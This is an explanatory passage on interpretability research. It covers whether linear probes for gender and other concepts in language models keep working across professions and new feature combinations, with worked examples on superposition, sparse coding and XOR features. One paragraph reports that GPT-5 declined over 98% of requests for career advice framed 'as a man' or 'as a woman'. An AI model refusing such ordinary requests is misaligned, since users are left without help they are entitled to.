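| Reverses the gap | −1 | +3 | −4 | −8 |

If "nurse" adds 1 to both people's scores, the direction still tracks gender as well as before. If both people instead score +1, the direction no longer tracks gender among nurses.

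A shift on its own is compatible with a linear representation. Suppose the activation is the sum of a part for gender, g, and a part for profession, p. The score along the direction w is then

w·(g + p) = w·g + w·p,

and w·p is the same for women and men. It is zero only if the profession's part lies at right angles to w. Most nurses in real text are women, so there is little reason to expect a right angle.

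When the two parts add, we can predict any one of the four scores from the other three. With a shift of 1, the predicted score for a female nurse is the male nurse's score plus the original gap, −1 + 4 = +3, which is the same arithmetic as in the king and queen equation. The interaction is the error in this prediction. Lee and colleagues want researchers who make geometric claims to specify a quantity, such as the angle between two subspaces, because different quantities predict different failures. The interaction is a more direct choice because it measures how far the two features are from adding.

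When "nurse" adds 3 to the gender score, a threshold of 0 labels every nurse female, even though the gap between male and female nurses' scores is unchanged. So you can't tell from accuracy at a fixed threshold whether the scores have shifted or have stopped tracking gender.

Probabilities can also suggest an interaction between gender and profession when the raw scores show none. A logistic probe converts scores of +2 and −2 into probabilities of being female of 0.88 and 0.12, a gap of 0.76. If both scores rise by 1, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.27, and the gap shrinks to 0.68. The raw scores still differ by 4, so the test for an interaction should use them.

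Each score should also be an average over many names, sentences and professions. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 2 points, 100 independent sentences per group give each average a standard error of 0.2. The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is 0.4. An interaction of −4 would then be easy to detect, but one of −0.5 could be chance.

If the gap vanishes, a new probe fitted on nurses alone would help show whether the model still represents their gender in another direction.

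### Why behaviour needs its own test

The scores measure whether gender is readable, but Lee and colleagues' scenario is about predicting what the model does. The researcher therefore needs to repeat the four comparisons on the model's output, for example on the log-odds of "she" over "he" as the next word. The researcher can also steer with the gender direction. If steering raises those log-odds by 2 when the prompt mentions no profession but leaves them unchanged for nurses, the direction has lost its effect for nurses, even if the probe still works.

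Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used a two-by-two design of this kind, with writing style in place of profession. They took real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One had more hedges, tag questions and other features that linguists associate with women's writing, and the other had fewer. They then told the model to sign off with a common male or female name.

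Style affected the complexity and formality of the responses. The gender of the name had virtually no effect, and style and gender did not interact significantly. Yet a linear probe on Llama 3.2 3B could identify the name's gender with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for style. The results for names suggest that a probe can detect a feature in a model even when that feature has little effect on the model's output. However, the output results appear to come from GPT-4, so the study doesn't show both findings in the same model.

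Van Koevering and Field also suggest that style and name gender occupy largely orthogonal subspaces. Their style probes reached 97.8% accuracy on requests with women's names and 97.6% on those with men's names. They fitted a separate probe for each group, so these results show that style is linear within each group, but not whether a single style direction would work for both.

### First names and occupations

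The clearest measurements of a shift come from An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They computed a gender direction for each of four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. For nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", they averaged each word's activations over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts, then took the main direction of variation in the differences between the two averages in each pair.

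None of the pairs contained first names, so names were a fair test of the direction. A classifier given only a name's score on the direction identified the name's usual gender 68% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier given the whole activation did about equally well, at 66% to 77%.

An and colleagues then combined 470 first names with 28 occupations in prompts such as "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" They compared the name's gender score before and after the occupation, and also tried the neutral word "person". In all four models, occupations dominated by women moved the score towards female, and those dominated by men moved it towards male. The probability that the model would answer "female" shifted in the same direction. This is not necessarily an error when the name is ambiguous. About 91% of the nurses in the collection of biographies that supplied the occupations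 were women, so "nurse" is good evidence that Jody is female.

In three of the models, occupation affected the answers less for strongly male or female names than for ambiguous ones. A constant shift in log-odds could produce this pattern without an interaction between the two features, because the same shift changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.98 only to 0.99. These three models' answers also tended to keep the gender the models associated with strongly gendered names, so occupation shifted the answers without causing a general loss of gender tracking.

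The gender score predicted the model's behaviour less well in a different task. An and colleagues took 270 biographies for each occupation, with names and pronouns removed, inserted each of the 470 names and asked the model for the person's occupation. Llama 3.1 8B recognised dietitians more often when they had women's names and pastors more often when they had men's names. The correlation between a name's femininity and the model's accuracy was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors.

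For each occupation, they also correlated the names' gender scores with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the gender score explained the bias, this internal correlation should have matched the one for accuracy. Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the two correlations was 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral 7B.

In Llama, the two measures had the same sign for 19 of the 28 occupations, but their sizes could differ greatly. The bias for nurses was among the strongest, at 0.66, while the internal correlation was only 0.12. For accountants, the internal correlation was −0.42 and the bias only −0.10. Someone who predicted the model's bias from the internal correlation would have underestimated its strength for nurses and overestimated it for accountants.

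Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, studied the gender of the user rather than that of a person in the text. They fitted probes on 2,500 artificial messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each message also mentioned other people with different attributes, so that a probe couldn't succeed simply by detecting a mention of a woman.

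The gender probe transferred well to messages that gave only a first name, with an AUROC of 0.989 in Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model. When users mentioned only their job, the probe's score followed the share of women in that job in the United States, with rank correlations between 0.785 and 0.866 in the three larger models. This is again a shift in the score. The job messages did not state the user's gender, so they can't be used to compare women's and men's scores and test whether mentioning a job weakens the direction.

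Steering along the gender direction changed the first names that models guessed for the user, so the direction affected at least some behaviour. GPT-5's responses also depended on how gender entered the conversation. It declined over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", but it answered when its stored notes about the user mentioned a sport associated with one gender, and its recommendations differed according to the sport.

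### One gender direction or several?

A direction could also fail to predict behaviour because the model represents gender in several places and the researcher has found only one of them. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) tested whether linear classifiers are enough to identify groups of people from a model's activations. On professional biographies labelled by pronoun, the linear classifiers detected gender almost perfectly in all 11 model families, with an area under the precision–recall curve between 0.97 and 1.00 (1 is perfect). Small nonlinear classifiers did no better.

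These biographies cover many professions, so one linear readout of gender can work across them. However, the pronouns make the task easy, and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of biographies. The study also doesn't show how many directions carry gender, because a linear classifier for a yes/no concept always uses one direction, even if others also carry the information. Schröder and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that one direction is enough for binary gender. Their results therefore support a linear readout, but the study doesn't test for a shift or a loss of tracking.

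In an informal experiment described in an online forum, the experimenter tried to remove gender information from GPT-2. They fitted a linear classifier to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, then removed its direction from the activations halfway through the network. A new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and the model's output barely changed. The experimenter had to remove more than five directions this way to affect the model's use of gender.

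A different method removed much more with a single direction. It searched for the direction whose removal would most hinder a classifier, while the classifier kept adapting. Removing that direction cut accuracy to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" would have fitted better. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original classifier's direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the average activation is (1, 2) for sentences about women and (−1, −2) for sentences about men, and the second coordinate is much noisier than the first. The classifier relies mainly on the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves the averages at 2 and −2 on the second, so a new classifier still works. Removing the direction (1, 2) instead moves both averages to the same point, which leaves a linear classifier with little to use.

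The GPT-2 experiment therefore shows that gender could be read along several directions, but not that the model needs several directions to represent it. The more effective direction may also have carried other information. In GPT-Neo, a smaller model of a similar type, removing the direction found by the same method damaged the model's abilities on every topic. Neither experiment varied the profession, so neither shows whether a profession changes what the direction represents.

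Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a model recognises gender with the same features that produce its stereotypes about professions. They had Gemma 2 9B label names as male or female and, in separate prompts, do the same for professions. In each layer, they zeroed the 100 sparse autoencoder features with the largest estimated effect on the name labels.

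Accuracy on names rose by 0.8%. Bias on professions, measured as the distance from an even split between male and female labels, fell by 6.1%. The model could therefore recognise gender without the features that had seemed most important for doing so, which suggests other features carried the same information. The removed features may also have been less specific to gender than their selection implied. Shan and Mueller found that the features their method ranked highest responded mostly to formal or technical language, with few explicit references to demographic groups.

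The paper concludes that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms. The gender results support this only modestly, because bias fell only slightly overall and did not change for most professions. The clearest reductions were for a few professions, such as cook and CEO. The results suggest that there are several directions with partly separate roles, but they can't show a loss of tracking, because no prompt combined a name with a profession.

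### Dutch job titles

*Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) comes closest to measuring a loss of tracking. Klein and colleagues trained a small version of BERT from scratch on 26 million words from Dutch books. They fitted a linear gender direction to words such as "father" and "queen" in context, and it classified gendered words left out of the fitting with about 92% accuracy. They then applied it to the job title in 5,148 sentences such as "The woman is a plumber".

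Many Dutch job titles have an unmarked form, historically masculine but now used for anyone, and a form with a female suffix. The table shows how often the unmarked forms fell on the male side of the threshold, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Type of job | Sentence about a man | Sentence about a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by men | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly done by women | 40% | 40% |

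The gender of the person in the sentence made almost no difference. In the top row, this could be because a large shift put the scores for both men and women far on the male side without changing the gap between them. A shift is less likely to explain the bottom row. Most of those titles were on the female side, so a wide gap should have moved more of them across the threshold when the sentence was about a man. A narrow gap could still go unnoticed if scores varied widely between titles, and only the raw scores would show it.

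Even so, the result does not demonstrate Lee and colleagues' scenario, because the experiment has no comparison without a profession. Klein and colleagues fitted the direction to gendered words, then applied it to a later word that need not be gendered. The direction might fail just as badly on "The woman is a person", in which case the profession would not be the cause. When the job title had a female suffix, 97% of titles for jobs mostly done by women and 83% of those for jobs mostly done by men fell on the female side, so the direction still responded to gender in the form of the word.

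The model may also have represented the woman's gender at the word "woman" without carrying it over to "plumber". Klein and colleagues measured only the job title, and only in the last layer. They did not test the model's behaviour, such as whether it would continue with "her" or "his". Adding neutral nouns to the same sentences would supply the missing half of the two-by-two test. The model's choice of pronoun would show whether it had lost the gender information or the probe had just failed to detect it.

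## Why new combinations of concepts can defeat a linear readout

A probe can fail on a new combination, such as a woman who is a plumber, even if the network has a fixed direction for every concept and adds the directions together. The usual cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, so a probe for one concept also picks up some of the others. This interference has no effect until the other concept is active, so it can go unnoticed until an input combines the two.

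### Three concepts in two dimensions

If activations are sums of concept directions, we can write an activation y as

y = Wz = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …,

where z lists how strongly each concept is present and the columns of W are the concepts' directions. Suppose there are three concepts but only two dimensions:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), w₃ = (−0.6, −0.8).

Strengths run from 0 to 1, and at most two concepts are active at once. The probe (1, 0) reads concept 1 correctly when no other concept is active. If concepts 1 and 2 are both at full strength, concept 2 adds −0.6 and the reading drops from 1 to 0.4. The probe (1, 0.75) is at right angles to w₂, which removes concept 2's effect on the reading but doubles concept 3's.

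| Concepts at full strength | Activation | Reading with (1, 0) | Reading with (1, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1.2, 0) | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.2 |

A probe with neither leak would have to be at right angles to both w₂ and w₃, and the only such vector in two dimensions is (0, 0).

Suppose a probe must detect whether concept 1 is above half strength. The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The probe (1, 0.75) with a threshold of 0.5 classifies every training example correctly, and no other straight boundary does. On the missing pair, its score is z₁ − 1.2z₃. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its accuracy is about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. All its errors are failures to detect concept 1 when it is above half strength.

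For any fixed strength of concept 3, the score still rises with concept 1. Concept 3 shifts the score, much as mentioning "nurse" might shift a gender score, but here the size of the shift varies from input to input, so moving the threshold can't correct it. Pooled training doesn't help either, because each pair needs a different boundary. Local linearity holds for every pair, but global linearity fails even though W never changes.

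The failure depends on concepts having graded strengths. If each concept were either fully on or fully off, the readout (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.2 would classify every case correctly, because the leaks would be too small to change the result.

The activation still contains the answer, because concepts 1 and 3 at full strength are the only combination of at most two concepts, with no negative strengths, that produces (0.4, −0.8). A method that works out which concepts are active can then use the right weights for that pair. Such a method is nonlinear because its weights depend on the input.

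### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that activations have the form Wz. Linear accessibility means that each concept also has a probe b whose weighted sum recovers its strength to within some error ε. For concept i, the probe gives

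bᵢ·y = zᵢ(bᵢ·wᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·wⱼ), summed over the other concepts j.

The sum on the right is the interference, which depends on the angles between the probe and the other concepts' directions. Two concepts with overlapping directions can therefore still be read perfectly if each probe is at right angles to the other concept's direction.

Let m be the number of concepts, k the largest number active at once and d the number of dimensions. With a nonlinear method, d needs to be only on the order of

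k log(m/k),

a result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering signals from few measurements when most of their entries are zero. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that d on the order of k² log m is enough, and that it must be at least on the order of

(k²/log k) log(m/k).

The k² comes in because leaks can add up. With k concepts active, each leak has to be smaller than about ε/k to keep the total below ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow in proportion to k².

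The proof of the lower bound shows that with too few dimensions, some probe must have at least 2k other concepts that each leak into it by more than ε/k. At least k of those leaks have the same sign, so an input with k such concepts active shifts the probe's reading by more than ε. The proof guarantees that such a combination exists, but not that it occurs in real text. Garg and colleagues extend the bound to yes/no concepts read with a threshold, and show that passing the score through an increasing activation function doesn't avoid the bound.

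*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the formulas that, with a million concepts and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical language model's activations have around 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

These figures leave out the formulas' constants, which could change them greatly. Barin Pacela and colleagues call a constant of 2 typical for the nonlinear case, and it would double the 920. With the constants in Garg and colleagues' construction, guaranteeing errors below 0.5 would take over two million dimensions, more than one per concept. Their lower bound for graded strengths also applies only if ε is above √5·k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 in this example and exceeds the whole range of strengths they allow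 (−1 to 1). Their stated condition for yes/no concepts is looser, and these numbers meet it. The formulas are a better guide to how the number of dimensions grows than to its exact value. Doubling the number of active concepts roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery and nearly quadruples those needed for linear recovery. Nobody knows how many concepts a real model stores or how many are active at once.

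### Training without one of the pairs

Barin Pacela and colleagues tested the consequences in simulations in a March 2026 paper, which they have since corrected. In their simplest case, the one above, training inputs combined concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and test inputs combined concepts 1 and 3. In larger versions, concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. The task was again to detect whether concept 1 was above half strength.

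They compared linear probes with classifiers that used the output of a sparse autoencoder or of per-input sparse coding. The autoencoder chooses its dictionary entries in a single step, with an encoder trained in advance. Sparse coding also describes an activation as a sum of a few dictionary directions, but it searches for the best description h of each new activation y, by minimising

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|.

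The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions or large strengths. The search doesn't use information about which concepts appeared together in training, but it needs a dictionary W, which usually has to be learned from data.

On the new combinations, sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.92 in simulations with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. In another simulation, with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions and 10 active at once, sparse coding reached 0.88 given at least 1,000 training examples. The linear probe reached 0.68, and all the sparse autoencoders did worse. But with thousands of concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn a good dictionary and was less accurate than the probe.

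Superposition may not account for all of the probe's losses, because the way the data are split introduces a confound. In the three-concept version, concept 3 is active in training only when concept 1 is absent, so a probe could learn to treat concept 3 as evidence against concept 1 even if there were three dimensions. But then a probe that ignores concept 3 would exist, and training on all three pairs would find it.

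### Why the authors blame the dictionary

When Barin Pacela and colleagues gave sparse coding the true dictionary W, a setup they call the oracle, its accuracy on the new combinations was about 0.97 at every size they tried, from 50 to 10,000 concepts. The activations therefore contain enough information to handle the new combinations, so the problem is solvable despite superposition and the missing pairs. Researchers can't use the oracle on a language model, because they don't know the model's true dictionary. The simulated activations also follow y = Wz exactly, which real ones may not.

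To find out which part of the sparse autoencoder was at fault, they kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder with the per-input search. The correlation between recovered and true strengths stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 when sparse coding learned its own dictionary. Since the same search did well with a better dictionary, they concluded that the dictionary was the main problem.

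The learned directions were indeed wrong. With 100 concepts, the directions from sparse coding had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, while most of the autoencoders levelled off lower. The Top-K autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each input, reached 0.93. With 5,000 concepts, neither approach found the right directions, and the similarities were only about 0.2 to 0.35. More data helped sparse coding with 100 concepts but did little for the autoencoders.

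The encoder can also fail on new combinations. In the three-concept case, Barin Pacela and colleagues gave an autoencoder a larger encoder, and it recovered the concepts' strengths almost perfectly for the pairs in its training data. But it encoded the new pair, concepts 1 and 3, as one of the training pairs. So a better dictionary alone might not be enough for an autoencoder to handle new combinations.

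They also tried the methods on two language models, using eight text-classification datasets with tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse coding, learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding beat the probe by 0.17 percentage points on both models. The test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, with no combinations held out, so the results don't test the failure seen in the simulations. They do show that sparse coding is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. Barin Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

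### Probes against sparse autoencoders under shift

The better evidence from real models on unfamiliar inputs comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B with probes that used sparse autoencoder entries, on 113 classification datasets. Eight of the datasets had a shifted test set. Three of these changed the language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment.

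Plain logistic regression generalised better than the autoencoder probes overall. The autoencoders also gave no consistent advantage when there was little training data, when one class was rare or when some of the labels were wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues then tested whether irrelevant entries caused the problem. For three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model rank a probe's eight autoencoder entries by relevance. Using only the top entry improved AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but they concluded that the third needed all eight. Irrelevant entries therefore explain only part of the problem.

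Barin Pacela and colleagues accept that probes do better than current autoencoders, but argue that this is because the autoencoders' dictionaries are badly learned, and that it doesn't show linear readouts are good enough. Their simulations support that argument. The shifts that Kantamneni and colleagues tested mostly change the language, names or difficulty of the text, and weren't designed to combine two familiar concepts for the first time. A simple probe is the better choice for those shifts, but neither study shows how much superposition hurts a probe on new combinations in a real language model.

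### The XOR puzzle

Probes may have another problem with new combinations, even if there are plenty of dimensions. In 2024 Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, reported that language models seem to represent the XOR of arbitrary features linearly. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities and their negations, and ran them through LLaMA-2-13B. One such XOR was whether the text began with "Alice" or the statement contained "not", but not both. A linear probe could read this almost perfectly, though it's hard to see why a model would need to compute it.

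If models represent such XORs strongly, a probe can fail because of a feature that never varied in its training data. Let a be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let b be +1 if the text begins with "Alice" and −1 otherwise. Their XOR is c = −ab. Suppose the activation is

(a, b, s·c),

where s is the strength of the XOR relative to the other two features. If the training data contain no "Alice" texts, b is always −1 and c always equals a. The difference of means is then proportional to (1, 0, s), and so is the direction that logistic regression finds with the usual penalty on squared weights. The probe's scores are

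- without "Alice": a(1 + s²)
- with "Alice": a(1 − s²).

At s = 0.5 the probe still classifies "Alice" texts correctly, but its margin shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75. At s = 1 the score for these texts is always 0, so the probe can't separate true ones from false ones. If s is above 1, it misclassifies every "Alice" text.

Checking for ordinary confounds would not reveal this, because a feature that never changes can't be correlated with truth. Including both kinds of text in the training data would solve the problem for "Alice", but the researcher would have to do the same for every feature the model represents.

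In practice, probes often transfer much better than this suggests. Marks's own truth probe worked on "Bob" statements after training only on "Alice" ones. The XOR also accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than the two separate features did, which corresponds to a small s. In an informal attempt to reproduce the finding on another model, using product reviews, probes got over 90% accuracy for the separate features but at most 75% for their XOR.

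Negation may be a case where s is large. Poulis and colleagues describe a direction that reverses under negation, which is the XOR of truth and "not". At layer 7 of their model, it accounted for nearly four times as much truth-related variance as the general direction did. That would make s² about 3.8, so the formula predicts that a probe trained on plain statements will rank negated ones backwards, which is what happened. However, this XOR isn't arbitrary. For a statement about a city's location, it encodes whether the city really is in the country named, which is useful for a model to represent.

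### Readable without being computed on purpose

One reply to Marks's puzzle is that the model doesn't compute most XORs separately. It just computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, perhaps because some of the same components help to produce both. Suppose the activation is (a, 0) without "Alice" and (a, 0.2a) with it. The direction for truth has turned by only about 11 degrees, yet the weights (1, −10) now read the XOR perfectly:

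- true, without "Alice": 1 − 0 = 1
- false, without "Alice": −1 − 0 = −1
- true, with "Alice": 1 − 2 = −1
- false, with "Alice": −1 + 2 = 1.

A truth probe trained on text without "Alice" would have weights (1, 0) and work equally well on text with and without "Alice". A truth probe can therefore transfer well even when the XOR is readable, if the change in the feature is small. This change is an interaction, which a two-by-two test can measure, and its size matters more than whether a probe can detect it.

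Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that such combinations can be readable even in a network that has learned nothing. They prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights linearly represents the AND of every pair of its input features, provided that few features are active at once. With features written as 0 or 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b),

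so if a probe can also read the separate features, it can read the XOR. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's results. Randomness is probably not the whole explanation, though. Marks had repeated the experiment on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, and concluded that the XORs did not arise just by chance. That leaves room for the explanation that they are side effects of useful computation.

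A later test with small trained networks helps explain why probes still transfer. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, usually with three inputs active and 1,000 hidden units. Nearly every hidden unit contributed to every output. Different weighted sums of the hidden units could also produce the XOR of a pair or recover a single input, but the XOR needed much larger weights. In a simplified version of the network, the largest combined weight on any group of units was 13.3 for the XOR and 4 for a single input.

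Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, so Newgas expects them to favour the single feature when both fit the training data. This is an inference from the weights, since no probe in the study was trained with one feature held constant and then tested with that feature changed. The penalty may also protect the probe only partially. In the example with s = 0.5, the penalised probe still puts some weight on the XOR and loses 40% of its margin when "Alice" appears.
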